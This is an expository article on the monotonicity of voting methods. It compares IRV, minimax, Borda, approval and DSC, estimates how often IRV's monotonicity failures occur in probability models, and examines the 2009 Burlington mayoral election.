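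So STAR voting is monotonic partly because of its ballot. If every voter had to use 4, 2 and 0 stars once each, STAR voting with three candidates would be identical to Baldwin's rule and would violate monotonicity in the same elections. The problem may also arise from how voters choose to score. Someone who has given B all 5 stars can raise A level with B, but can put A ahead only by taking stars from B. The proof doesn't cover that change, though a voter whose favourite has changed may naturally make it.

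### What tied ranks change

Approval-IRV, which counts a full vote for each candidate in joint first place, gives voters part of the same freedom on ranked ballots. Delemazure and Peters prove that a winning candidate A still wins after rising into a tie on a ballot. They show that the original order of elimination remains valid, because in every round A has at least as many votes as before and the other candidates have the same number.

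They point out that a version of Baldwin's rule has the same property if a candidate's points on a ballot depend on how many candidates are ranked strictly above it. When A moves up to B's rank, B keeps its points because no new candidate is above it. When A then moves past B, B loses a point under this rule. Under Approval-IRV, B loses its whole vote if the two were tied for first. On a STAR ballot, B would keep the same number of stars throughout.

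Delemazure and Peters see a practical use for raising a candidate into a tie. A voter who ranks B first and A second, but sees that A is the stronger candidate, can move A up to share first place with B. If A was already winning, this change won't make A lose.

If every voter sorted the candidates into just two ranks, Approval-IRV would elect the candidate with the most ballots in the upper rank, and so would be monotonic. But voters who are free to give strict rankings may well do so. In San Francisco's 2019 election for mayor, Delemazure and Peters found only 899 ballots out of 206,117 that could be read as rankings with ties. That figure probably understates how many voters would want to tie candidates, because the rules treated tied ranks as a mistake.

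### The condition they share

Committees often use an even simpler multi-stage method, a fixed agenda. They might vote on B against C, then on the winner against A. If A wins under this agenda, raising A on some ballots doesn't affect the first vote, so A faces the same opponent and still wins. If A is in the first vote, A still wins it and then faces the same third candidate. A fixed agenda is therefore monotonic, but in a cycle the order of the votes decides the result. In the 27-ballot election, whichever candidate is left out of the first vote wins.

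The agenda, average-score elimination and STAR voting can all end in a majority vote between A and one opponent. Raising A never keeps A out of that vote, and A still beats everyone A beat before. So, leaving ties aside, such a method is monotonic exactly when raising A, when A is winning, cannot replace A's opponent with one who beats A.

Average-score elimination with three candidates meets this condition because C cannot rise above a fixed average. STAR voting meets it because A's stars do not affect whether B or C has the higher total. Black's rule has no final, but it meets a similar condition. When A has the highest Borda score, A can lose only to a Condorcet winner, and raising A cannot turn a rival into one. Lowest-score elimination violates the condition whenever raising A moves B below a stronger opponent.

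## Ranked and rated methods without elimination

When a method eliminates nobody, raising A on some ballots cannot change which opponents A faces. Most such methods give every candidate a tally and elect the one with the best tally, which makes monotonicity easy to prove. If raising A can never worsen A's tally or improve a rival's, A stays ahead of every candidate it already led.

### Positional scores

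Every single-stage method with points (1, *s*, 0) is monotonic, including plurality, the Borda count and anti-plurality. When a voter moves candidate A up one place, A's score cannot fall, the score of the rival A passes cannot rise, and no other score changes. The same proof works for any number of candidates, as long as no place is worth fewer points than the place below it.

When a voter moves the winner above a rival in a ranking, the rival can lose points. This loss causes the monotonicity failures under lowest-score elimination, but it is harmless in a single-stage count because the order of the losers doesn't affect who wins.

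### Head-to-head results

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the narrowest. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate has no defeats and wins.

Suppose A wins under minimax and some voters then raise A. A does no worse against any rival, so A's worst defeat cannot grow. The rivals do no better against A and the same against each other, so none of their worst defeats can shrink, and A still wins. Holliday and Pacuit (2024), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, use the same reasoning to show that if a voter moves a tied winner from last place to first, that candidate becomes the only winner.

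In the 27-ballot election, each candidate loses one head-to-head contest, and A's defeat is the narrowest both before and after three voters change BAC to ABC. Here are the tallies for A, B and C, in that order:

| | Plurality score | Borda score | Margin of worst defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 9, 8 | 15.5, 13, 12 | 1, 9, 7 |
| After | 13, 6, 8 | 17, 11.5, 12 | 1, 15, 7 |
| Winner | A, then A | A, then A | A, then A |

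B falls behind C in both scores, but A stays ahead of them both.

In *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, Woodall (1997) alternatively describes minimax as electing the candidate who needs the fewest extra ballots to become the Condorcet winner. On the original 27 ballots, A needs two, C needs eight and B needs ten.

Several other methods settle a three-candidate cycle in the same way, by disregarding the narrowest majority:

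- Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the widest to the narrowest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts A over B and B over C, then skips C over A.
- The Schulze method compares chains of majorities, each as strong as its weakest link. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 7, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 1.
- Split Cycle discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated.

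Brandt and colleagues show that with three candidates these methods always agree with minimax, even when margins are equal and several candidates tie. The proof for minimax therefore covers them all. It also covers Dodgson's rule, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. With more candidates, these methods can disagree, and each needs its own proof. Dodgson's rule can then violate monotonicity, as in examples by Fishburn that Woodall cites.

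Copeland's method is monotonic because raising A cannot take a head-to-head win from A or give one to a rival. But in a three-candidate cycle each candidate has one win, so all three tie. This happens in the 27-ballot election both before and after the change, so the winner depends on the tie-breaker. If IRV breaks the tie, monotonicity fails again, with A winning before the change and C after it.

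### Ratings

Approval voting lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Score voting adds up numerical ratings. Majority judgment compares the candidates' median grades. In all three, a voter can raise A's rating without changing any other candidate's. That cannot reduce A's approvals, total or median, and it does not change the rivals' tallies. If medians are equal, majority judgment removes one median grade from each tied candidate and compares the new medians. Higher grades for A cannot lower any of these medians either. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (2014) proves the approval case in one sentence.

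One objection is that these proofs use a definition written for ratings, while the original criterion concerns rankings. FairVote makes a similar complaint about another criterion, which requires a candidate to win if most voters consider that candidate the best. Approval voting fails this criterion, and FairVote says some advocates respond by rewording it.

The monotonicity criterion applies to approval voting without rewording. An approval ballot is a ranking with two levels, and *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) defines monotonicity for rankings with ties. Under that definition, when a voter raises A, candidates below A must stay below A, candidates tied with A must not end up above A, and the order of the other candidates must not change. Adding an approval for A meets all three conditions.

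Score voting is less straightforward, because ratings contain information that rankings leave out. Suppose a voter rates B 5, A 4 and C 0, then changes the ratings to A 5, B 4 and C 3. In the ranking, the voter has only moved A above B. But A's lead over C on this ballot has shrunk from four points to two. If enough voters did this, A could lose to C.

With three candidates, this problem disappears if all voters use the full scale, giving 5 to their favourite and 0 to their last choice, because only the second-place rating can vary. When A moves up, A's rating cannot fall. The candidate whom A passes drops from first to second or from second to third, so their rating cannot rise. The other candidate stays in first or last place and keeps the same rating. Score voting is therefore monotonic in terms of rankings too, provided that voters use the full scale and change their ratings only when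 their rankings change. The same is true of approval voting when everyone approves their first choice and not their last.

### What scores and ratings give up

Plurality can elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. In an example from Woodall, 30 voters rank A first and B second, 25 rank B first and A second, and 45 vote only for C. C wins, although A and B would each beat C by 55 to 45.

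The Borda count never elects such a candidate, but it can pass over a Condorcet winner, even one with a majority of first preferences. Woodall's example has just over half the voters voting ABC and the rest BCA. If the numbers are 51 and 49, A has 51 points and B has 74.5, so B wins. A different value for second place does not solve the problem in general. Brandt and colleagues report an 11-voter election in which every value gives the wrong result from Condorcet's point of view:

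| Ballot | ABC | BAC | BCA | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A beats each rival by 6 to 5. But A scores 4 + 4*s*, B scores 5 + 4*s* and C scores only 2 + 3*s*, so B finishes one point ahead of A whatever *s* is. This is the smallest election in which all these methods elect the same wrong candidate.

A majority's favourite can also lose under approval and score voting. Suppose 60 voters like A best, 40 like B best, and every voter approves both their favourite and C. C wins with 100 approvals to A's 60. If A's supporters had approved only A, A would have won with 60.

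Under majority judgment, new supporters can also make their favourite lose. Suppose three voters give A grades of 0, 3 and 3, and give B grades of 2, 2 and 5. A wins with a median of 3 against B's 2. If two more voters each give A a 5 and B a 4, A's median stays at 3 but B's rises to 4, so B wins. Majority judgment therefore violates positive involvement, although it is monotonic.

### What head-to-head methods give up

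Head-to-head methods elect the Condorcet winner, but they fail later-no-harm, under which adding a lower choice to a ballot must not hurt a candidate already on it. Here is an election with 100 voters:

| Ballot | A only | BAC | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 49 | 22 | 29 |

B beats A by 51 to 49, A beats C by 71 to 29, and C beats B by 29 to 22. A's defeat is the narrowest, so minimax elects A. If A's 49 supporters add B as their second choice, B beats C by 71 to 29 and still beats A. B is then the Condorcet winner and minimax elects B, so A's supporters have made their favourite lose by adding a second choice. The Borda count also elects B after this change, by 61 points to 60.

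Woodall proves that no method can both satisfy later-no-harm and always elect a Condorcet winner. His theorems apply to methods that treat voters alike and candidates alike, depend only on the proportion of voters who cast each possible ballot, and rarely produce ties.

Incomplete ballots create another difficulty. Suppose 11 people vote for A and then B, 7 vote only for B, and 12 vote only for C. Minimax elects A because A's only defeat, by one vote to C, is smaller than B's or C's. But more voters rank C first than rank A at all. Woodall thinks this is serious if the people who voted only for C were rejecting the other two, but less so if they were indifferent between them. He also shows that a Condorcet method must elect A in this example to satisfy positive involvement. If it elected B, adding two BA ballots would make A the Condorcet winner, so B would lose because of new voters who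 ranked B first. If it elected C, adding five CB ballots would make B the Condorcet winner, and C would lose in the same way.

Moulin's theorem shows that Condorcet methods also fail participation when there are four or more candidates. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) showed that this conflict begins at exactly 12 voters, because a computer search found a Condorcet method that satisfies participation with up to 11.

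The 27-ballot election illustrates a step used in such arguments. Suppose a Condorcet method elected B from the original ballots, and two more people then voted BAC. A would still beat B, now by 7 votes, and would beat C by 1. The method would have to switch to A, so B would lose because of two voters who ranked B first. A Condorcet method that satisfies positive involvement therefore cannot elect B from the original ballots. This reasoning always leaves someone to elect when there are three candidates, but with four, participation allows enough steps like this to rule out everyone.

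Moulin also proved that the conflict does not arise with three candidates, because minimax satisfies participation if a fixed order of the candidates breaks ties. Brandt and colleagues have since shown that there is little alternative. Their theorem is about three candidates and strict rankings, and it assumes three things:

- the method always elects a Condorcet winner;
- doubling every ballot does not change the result;
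- no voter gets a better result by staying at home, judging a tie by the tied candidate whom that voter likes best.

Any such method can elect only minimax winners. The assumptions do not include monotonicity, but they imply it whenever the result does not depend on a tie-breaker.

Holliday and Pacuit reach the same conclusion from different assumptions. Their result extends May's theorem on majority voting from two candidates to three, and it also covers ballots with ties. They assume that a method treats voters alike and candidates alike, and that it meets these conditions:

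- If one voter moves a winning candidate from last place to first, that candidate becomes the only winner.
- The method satisfies positive involvement.
- Adding a losing candidate B cannot make A lose if A would be the only winner without B and would beat B head to head.
- A winner still wins if every ballot is doubled.
- A winner still wins if six voters join, one with each strict ranking.

In elections with two or three candidates, any method that meets all these conditions must choose from the minimax winners. Holliday and Pacuit also show that the result does not require treating voters alike, and that a requirement to elect Condorcet winners can replace the condition about adding a losing candidate. The Borda count meets all the original conditions except the one about adding a losing candidate.

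IRV violates the condition about moving a winner from last place to first, as Miller's 100-voter profile shows.

Holliday and Pacuit do not claim that their conditions are the best ones. But the result matters in practice because Foley and Maskin proposed in 2024 that American general elections should have three candidates and use minimax. Voters would answer three head-to-head questions instead of ranking the candidates. The theorem still applies, even if a voter's answers form a cycle.

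With more candidates, Condorcet methods face a harder choice. In early 2026, Holliday proved that no method for elections of every size can meet four conditions:

- It always elects a Condorcet winner.
- It never elects a candidate who loses to every rival head to head.
- It satisfies positive involvement.
- If several candidates tie, one suitable extra ballot can make any of them the only winner.

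The proof uses elections with five candidates, and Holliday leaves open whether any method can meet the conditions with four. With three, minimax meets them all if the extra ballot may contain ties. Raising the limit on extra ballots for breaking a tie to any fixed number does not remove the conflict. The conflict also remains if the second condition is replaced by one requiring that adding or removing a clone, a candidate nearly identical to another, not affect which of the other candidates win or whether at least one clone wins.

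Holliday shows that a method can meet any three of the conditions. The Borda count fails only the first, minimax only the second, ranked pairs only the third and Split Cycle only the fourth. All four methods are monotonic, so the theorem limits which other conditions a monotonic method can meet but gives no reason to abandon monotonicity. Minimax fails the second condition when, for example, three candidates form a cycle with wide margins and a fourth loses narrowly to each of them, because it then elects the fourth.

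### The trade-off defence of IRV

FairVote considers later-no-harm more important than monotonicity because, it says, later-no-harm affects how people vote. Some voters will list only one candidate if a second choice might defeat their favourite. Voters who understand this will have an advantage over those who follow the instructions and rank everyone. FairVote says there is substantial evidence that some voters hold back their lower choices, but its article gives no figures.

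In the election with 49 A-only ballots, IRV eliminates B, who has 22 first preferences, and A then beats C by 71 to 29. The result is the same if A's supporters list B second, because IRV doesn't use their second choices while A is still in the count.

But this protection means that IRV still eliminates B first, even though majorities prefer B to each rival once A's supporters list B. The philosopher Michael Dummett called later-no-harm "quite unreasonable". One can reasonably think that a second choice should count when it shows that most voters prefer another candidate to the winner.

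FairVote also argues that monotonic methods "tend to fail the majority and later-no-harm criteria". A theorem by Woodall gives this some support, but it also involves later-no-help, which requires that adding a lower choice does not help a candidate already on the ballot. Woodall proves that a method satisfying majority, later-no-harm and later-no-help must violate monotonicity. The majority condition in the theorem requires that if more than half the voters rank the same group of candidates above everyone else, someone from that group wins. Under later-no-harm and later-no-help, the second choices of A's supporters cannot affect whether A wins, so a method has very limited ways to use them.

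A monotonic method can therefore keep both of the criteria that FairVote mentions if it gives up later-no-help. One that does so is descending solid coalitions (DSC), a close relative of descending acquiescing coalitions (DAC), the method that Woodall recommended over IRV. Each of these methods gives up a different one of the four conditions:

| | Monotonicity | Majority | Later-no-harm | Later-no-help |
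|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| IRV | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DAC | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DSC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

DSC counts how many voters rank each possible group of candidates above everyone outside it. It then goes through the groups from the largest count to the smallest, removing the candidates outside each group unless that would leave nobody. In the original 27-ballot election, the group of A and B has the most support, with 11 voters, so C is removed. The next largest groups are A alone and A with C, with 10 voters each, ahead of B alone with 9. Both exclude B, so A wins. After the change, A alone has 13 voters and wins immediately.

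Although DSC removes candidates in stages, it is monotonic because raising A cannot reduce the support of any group that contains A or increase the support of any group that does not. It satisfies later-no-harm because adding a lower choice to a ballot can only add support for groups that contain everyone already listed. DAC works the same way on strict rankings, but it fails later-no-harm because, on incomplete ballots, it also counts a voter as supporting a group if they have not ranked any outsider above a member.

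DSC's weakness is that voters can help their favourite candidate by ranking someone else below that candidate. Suppose 40 people vote only for C, 35 vote only for A, and 25 vote for B and then A. C wins because its group is the largest. If A's supporters add B as their second choice, 60 voters rank A and B above C, which rules out C, and A then beats B by 35 to 25. A's supporters therefore have a reason to list B even if they have no preference between B and C. DSC can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner, as in the 11-voter election, where it elects B instead of A.

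FairVote overstates a real trade-off. Later-no-harm is a reason to prefer IRV to minimax or the Borda count for those who value it more than electing Condorcet winners or satisfying monotonicity. But it is not enough to justify IRV's monotonicity failures, because DSC satisfies later-no-harm and is also monotonic. Defending IRV on these grounds also requires arguing that later-no-help is worth more than monotonicity, or that DSC is too complicated for public elections.

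## How often failures occur in calculated and simulated electorates

How much IRV's failures should count against it depends partly on how common they are. Full rankings from real elections are often hard to obtain, so many estimates come from mathematical models of voters.

These estimates give the share of profiles that are vulnerable to a monotonicity failure. A rate of 5% means that in 5% of the model's elections, some group of voters could produce a failure by raising or lowering a candidate on their ballots, whether or not any voters do so. Lepelley and colleagues stress this limit and call such profiles "potentially paradoxical".

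### The probability models

Under impartial culture, each voter independently picks one of the six strict rankings with equal probability. In a large electorate, chance differences between voters almost cancel out. With 30 million voters, each candidate averages 10 million first preferences and typically deviates from that by only about 2,600. Nearly every large election is therefore very close to a three-way tie, and the head-to-head contests are also very close to ties.

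The impartial anonymous culture, which treats every possible set of vote totals for the six rankings as equally likely, produces far more varied elections. A candidate's share of first preferences still averages a third, but its standard deviation is about 18 percentage points. Landslides are common, and only a minority of elections are close three-way contests.

Spatial models start from positions instead of rankings. Anthony Quas studied a one-dimensional model in which voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, three candidates take random positions on it, and each voter prefers the nearer candidates. Suppose the candidates stand at 0.22, 0.50 and 0.80. They receive 36%, 29% and 35% of first preferences. The middle candidate drops out, and the left one wins by 51% to 49%. If 7% of all voters move from the right candidate to the left one, the right candidate drops out instead, and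 the middle candidate wins by 57% to 43%.

Warren Smith (2010), in *3-Candidate Instant Runoff Voting*, simulated 250 billion IRV elections to compare these three models. (This is not the Smith who proved the 1973 theorem.) The percentages of vulnerable profiles were:

| | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture | One-dimensional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward failure | 12.2% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
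| Downward failure | 4.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Both | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0% |
| At least one | 15.2% | 5.7% | 6.9% |

Warren Smith campaigns against IRV, but his 2010 figures agree with published exact results wherever the page compares the two. His earlier page, *(non)Monotonicity and Instant Runoff Voting* (2009), gave downward rates less than half as high for the first two models. A correction on that page directs readers to the 2010 figures.

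### Exact rates for large electorates

Lepelley and colleagues calculated the rates under the impartial anonymous culture exactly. As the number of voters grows, the proportions of vulnerable profiles approach these limits:

| Elimination by | Upward | Downward | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality scores (IRV) | 13/288 (4.5%) | 17/864 (2.0%) | 17/2304 (0.7%) | 397/6912 (5.7%) |
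| Anti-plurality scores | 1/18 (5.6%) | 7/108 (6.5%) | 5/1296 (0.4%) | 151/1296 (11.7%) |

Anti-plurality elimination is about twice as vulnerable overall as IRV, mostly because of downward failures. Lepelley and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer IRV. They also conclude that failures can hardly be called extremely rare, at least in large electorates.

Downward failure under IRV and upward failure under anti-plurality elimination always benefit the voters who cause them. As a rough estimate, if voters were rational and perfectly informed, one could therefore expect failures in at least 2.0% of profiles under IRV and 5.6% under anti-plurality elimination.

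Small electorates have lower rates:

| Voters | IRV, upward | IRV, downward | Anti-plurality, upward | Anti-plurality, downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 60 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 120 | 3.6% | 1.3% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 192 | 3.9% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 6.1% |

The calculation leaves out ties, which matters when a single vote is a large share of the total. With 24 voters, upward failure under IRV requires C to have more than 6 and fewer than 8 first preferences, so exactly 7.

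### How the count gives 13/288

The figure for upward failure under IRV comes from counting the profiles vulnerable to it. When A wins and C is eliminated first, a profile is vulnerable if C has more than a quarter of the first preferences (*c* > *n*/4) and beats A head to head.

For given values of *a*, *b* and *c*, the remaining question is how each candidate's voters divide between their two possible second choices:

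- A's voters can divide in any way, which gives about *a* possibilities.
- A must beat B, so more than *n*/2 − *a* of C's voters must rank A second. That leaves about *c* − (*n*/2 − *a*) possibilities, which equals *n*/2 − *b*.
- C must beat A, so more than *n*/2 − *c* of B's voters must rank C second. That leaves about *b* − (*n*/2 − *c*) possibilities, which equals *n*/2 − *a*.

Multiplying these gives *a*(*n*/2 − *a*)(*n*/2 − *b*) profiles. We add this product over every allowed set of first preferences. C's total must lie between *n*/4 and *n*/3, and A and B must each have more than C. For large *n*, the sum is about 13*n*⁵/207,360.

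Any of the three candidates could win, and either of the other two could be eliminated first, so there are six equal groups of vulnerable profiles. Together they contain about 13*n*⁵/34,560 profiles. There are about *n*⁵/120 possible profiles in total, so about 13/288 of them are vulnerable.

Lepelley and colleagues give exact formulas for the number of vulnerable profiles when the number of voters is a multiple of 12. They checked these formulas against complete lists of the profiles for fairly small electorates. With 24 voters, the formula gives 1,368 vulnerable profiles out of 118,755.

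### Borda elimination and other weights

In *Borda elimination rule and monotonicity paradoxes in three-candidate elections*, Smaoui, Lepelley and Moyouwou (2016) derived formulas for Baldwin's rule under the same model. They found that it avoids monotonicity failures better than elimination by plurality or anti-plurality scores.

Part of the reason is that Baldwin's rule can fail only in a majority cycle, and only 6.25% of profiles contain one. Not all of these are vulnerable. In a downward failure, voters move B below C, which transfers points from B to C without changing their combined score. Both can therefore finish above the original winner, A, only if A's Borda score is below average. This is true in a third of cyclic profiles, so the rate of downward vulnerability is 1/48, or 2.1%.

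Upward failure needs enough BAC and CBA ballots to put B behind C. About half of the cyclic profiles have enough, and integrating over them gives a rate of 53/1728, or 3.1%. In all, 4.4% of profiles are vulnerable in at least one direction, compared with 5.7% under IRV. The improvement comes entirely from fewer upward failures, since the downward rate is very slightly higher than IRV's.

The overall rate is lower for Borda scores than for either extreme, so the value of *s* that minimises it must lie between 0 and 1, though not necessarily at 1/2. Felsenthal and Nurmi quote a 2018 study in which Lepelley and colleagues found that, when there is a Condorcet winner, Baldwin's rule, which uses Borda scores, is the only lowest-score elimination rule immune to these failures. Average-score elimination is monotonic with three candidates, so its rate is zero in all these models.

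### Single-peaked preferences

When every single-peaked profile is equally likely, the limiting rate of upward failure under IRV falls from 4.5% to 5/288, or 1.7%. Under anti-plurality elimination, the limiting rate of downward failure falls from 6.5% to 5/108, or 4.6%. Lepelley and colleagues proved that downward failure under IRV and upward failure under anti-plurality elimination both have a rate of zero.

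A left-to-right political spectrum does not make IRV safe from monotonicity failure. Upward failure in single-peaked profiles requires the centrist to drop out first, which rarely happens if all such profiles are equally likely. These profiles contain four kinds of ballot, and the centrist comes first on two of them, so under that assumption the centrist averages half of the first preferences.

Quas's one-dimensional model also produces single-peaked profiles, but it gives a rate of 5/72, or 6.9%, four times as high. In this model, the centrist often loses first preferences to the candidates on both sides. In 19.4% of the elections in Warren Smith's simulation, the centrist was eliminated first despite being the Condorcet winner. Upward failure was possible in the roughly one-third of these cases where the centrist had more than a quarter of the first preferences.

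In 2014, Joseph Ornstein and Robert Norman published a two-dimensional spatial model of three-candidate elections with various distributions of voter opinion. Miller reports that between 0.7% and 51% of their simulated profiles were vulnerable to upward failure, depending on the set-up. When every candidate had at least a quarter of the first preferences, the range was 15% to 51%, with the highest rates in the closest contests. Ornstein and Norman did not examine downward failure.

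### Miller's simulations

To measure how the rate depends on closeness, Miller generated three samples of 256,000 profiles, with about 30 million voters in each profile. He drew each candidate's first preferences from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 million. The standard deviations in the three samples were 1.2 million, 2.4 million and 3.3 million, so the samples ranged from mostly close contests to more uneven ones.

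Each candidate's voters then divided between the other two candidates. On average they split evenly, but the split varied from profile to profile, with a standard deviation of one-sixth of that candidate's voters. The results were:

| Spread of first preferences | Upward | Downward | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 31.2% | 9.3% | 4.2% | 36.3% |
| 2.4 million | 16.4% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19.5% |
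| 3.3 million | 10.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 12.5% |

These totals depend heavily on the chosen spread, but the three samples look almost the same for equally close elections. Miller measures closeness by the last-placed candidate's share of first preferences.

Upward failure is impossible when the last-placed candidate has less than 25% of first preferences. Just above this threshold, about 10% to 15% of profiles are vulnerable to it, and the rate rises to about 45% in the closest contests. Downward failure first appears when the last-placed candidate has about 20%, and its rate reaches about 15% in the closest contests. More than half of the closest profiles are vulnerable to at least one of the two failures.

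The upward rate approaches a half when the three candidates are almost level on first preferences. C's voters then decide whether A beats B, and B's voters decide whether C beats A. In Miller's model these two groups divide independently, and each is equally likely to favour either side. So when A wins, there is about an even chance that C would have beaten A.

Profiles with majority cycles are especially vulnerable. In a cycle, the eliminated candidate always beats the IRV winner, so upward failure is possible whenever the eliminated candidate has more than a quarter of the first preferences. In the sample with the smallest spread, 99.2% of cyclic profiles were vulnerable. But cycles made up only a fifth of that sample, and more than a third of the profiles vulnerable to upward failure had a Condorcet winner.

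Miller also generated samples with restricted preferences. In some, one candidate is a centrist whom nobody ranks last. In others, two candidates appeal to the same voters and nobody ranks the third candidate second. Only upward failure is possible in these samples:

| Sample | Every candidate above a quarter | Vulnerable, of these | Vulnerable, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist, equal average support | 69.1% | 33.3% | 23.0% |
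| Centrist with less support | 13.2% | 80.5% | 10.6% |
| Outer candidate with less support | 13.2% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Similar pair, equal average support | 69.1% | 19.3% | 13.4% |
| Similar pair, stronger third candidate | 57.6% | 29.3% | 16.9% |

In the two samples with a weaker candidate, that candidate averages 6 million first preferences and the others average 12 million. If the weaker candidate is the centrist, close contests are uncommon, but four out of five of them are vulnerable because the centrist is usually eliminated first. If the weaker candidate is on one side, the centrist usually survives and the rate is very low.

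These samples also show that closer elections do not always have a higher failure rate. When all three candidates have equal average support, the centrist is last in a third of profiles however close the election is, so the rate stays at about a third past the threshold. When the centrist has less support, the rate falls in the closest contests, because one of the outer candidates is then more likely to be last.

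*The Effect of Close Elections on the Likelihood of Voting Paradoxes* (2025) notes the well-established result that, when preferences are unrestricted, monotonicity failures become significantly more frequent as elections get closer. It finds that closeness also significantly affects other voting paradoxes under the impartial anonymous culture, for both one-stage points methods and elimination rules.

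### Why the estimates differ so much

A model's rate of upward failure under IRV is the share of profiles in which all three candidates have more than a quarter of the first preferences, multiplied by the share of those profiles that are vulnerable.

| Model | Every candidate above a quarter | Vulnerable, of these | Vulnerable, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Almost 100% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
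| Impartial anonymous culture | 13.3% | 34.0% | 4.5% |
| One-dimensional model | 18.8% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Miller, smallest spread | 98.2% | 31.8% | 31.2% |
| Miller, largest spread | 48.3% | 21.2% | 10.2% |

The impartial anonymous culture has a low overall failure rate because it produces few close three-way contests. About a third of those contests are vulnerable, a higher proportion than under impartial culture.

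Impartial culture has the opposite pattern. Its elections are all extremely close, and the second preferences are also almost evenly divided. A candidate who is slightly behind on first preferences therefore tends to lose head to head as well, so C seldom beats A. In Miller's closest elections, second preferences vary much more than first preferences, so C's last place is a poor predictor of whether C would beat A.

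Morton obtains an upward failure rate of only 2.1% from a "quasi-impartial" model, which treats every division of first preferences as equally likely, and then every division of each candidate's voters between their two possible second choices. All three candidates have more than a quarter of first preferences in only 6.25% of such profiles. The impartial anonymous culture makes even divisions more likely, because there are more ways to fill in the second preferences when the first preferences are close to equal. This difference more than doubles the failure rate.

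Plassmann and Tideman (2014), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, simulated profiles with the same statistical distribution as those in actual elections. According to Miller, about 1% of these profiles were vulnerable to monotonicity failure under IRV, an even lower rate, because close three-way contests are scarce. Miller argues that IRV itself could make such contests more common by giving third candidates more reason to stand and voters more reason to support them. If so, a model fitted to elections under other methods would underestimate the rate under IRV.

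Some high estimates cover only elections in which IRV and plurality elect different candidates, a group that includes all downward failures under IRV. Warren Smith finds that 35.9% of these elections are vulnerable in at least one direction under impartial culture, 26.5% under the impartial anonymous culture and 9.7% in the one-dimensional model. In Miller's sample with the middle spread, the figure is 41.0%. These figures are a fair measure of the risk when IRV changes the result, but they do not apply to IRV elections in general.

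One very low estimate seems to be mistaken. Miller cites a 1996 calculation by Crispin Allard, which other writers used to claim that IRV-like elections throughout the United Kingdom would produce a failure less than once a century. Warren Smith argues that Allard's probability was about 1,000 times too small. Smith says Allard considered only downward failure, miscalculated the volume of the region of vulnerable profiles, and forgot to multiply by six, the number of ways to assign the three candidates to their roles.

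Quas proved that under the impartial anonymous culture, the probability that an IRV profile is vulnerable to upward failure approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows, and Warren Smith sketches a similar proof for impartial culture. When there are many candidates, some rival almost certainly beats the winner head to head. Suppose that everyone who prefers the winner to this rival now puts the winner first. The winner then has slightly less than half of the first preferences. The remaining ballots all rank the rival above the winner, which gives the rival about twice as many first preferences as any other remaining candidate. The rival therefore reaches the final round and wins. The argument does not show that such failures are likely to happen, because it requires almost half the electorate to vote for the winner in a coordinated way.

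## What ballots from actual elections show

A ballot record can show that an election was vulnerable to a monotonicity failure, but not that extra support actually made a candidate lose, because that depends on ballots the voters never cast. Miller describes the problem as mostly "hidden from view" for this reason. McCune and Wilson (2025) explain in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* that when researchers write that an election "demonstrates" a monotonicity paradox, they mean only that it was vulnerable to one.

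In actual elections, unlike the examples so far, many voters leave some candidates unranked. According to *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), such partial ballots are common everywhere except in a handful of elections from the Australian state of Victoria. The ballot studies below treat unranked candidates as tied for last place, and a ballot that ranks neither finalist drops out of the count.

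Partial ballots change the conditions for upward failure under IRV. C must still have more than a quarter of the first preferences and beat A head to head, but this is no longer enough, because some of B's ballots won't pass to C. Failure also depends on how much C's lead over A shrinks when some of B's voters switch to A. As before, a BAC voter who switches doesn't reduce the lead and a BCA voter reduces it by two. A voter who listed only B reduces it by one.

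### Burlington, 2009

The best-known case is the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. The three leading candidates were Kiss, a Progressive, Wright, a Republican, and Montroll, a Democrat. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballot counts once the minor candidates are out:

| First choice | Kiss second | Wright second | Montroll second | No second choice | Total |
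|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 371 | 2,043 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Wright | 495 | – | 1,513 | 1,289 | 3,297 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | 767 | – | 455 | 2,554 |

Montroll was eliminated with 28.9% of first preferences, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll was the Condorcet winner, beating Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.

Graham-Squire and McCune produce the failure by moving Kiss to the top of 750 of Wright's ballots, 450 that listed only Wright and 300 that listed Kiss second. This leaves Wright with 2,547 first preferences, seven fewer than Montroll, so Wright is eliminated. Montroll then beats Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927.

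Whether Kiss loses depends on which of Wright's voters switch to him. Wright must lose at least 744 first preferences to fall behind Montroll, but Montroll's head-to-head lead over Kiss is only 590. If all 744 came from people who voted only for Wright, Kiss would overtake Montroll and still win. Only 495 of Wright's voters listed Kiss second, too few to put Wright behind Montroll on their own. With the right mixture of ballots, Kiss loses if 744 to 1,084 of Wright's voters switch, which is between 8% and 12% of everyone who voted.

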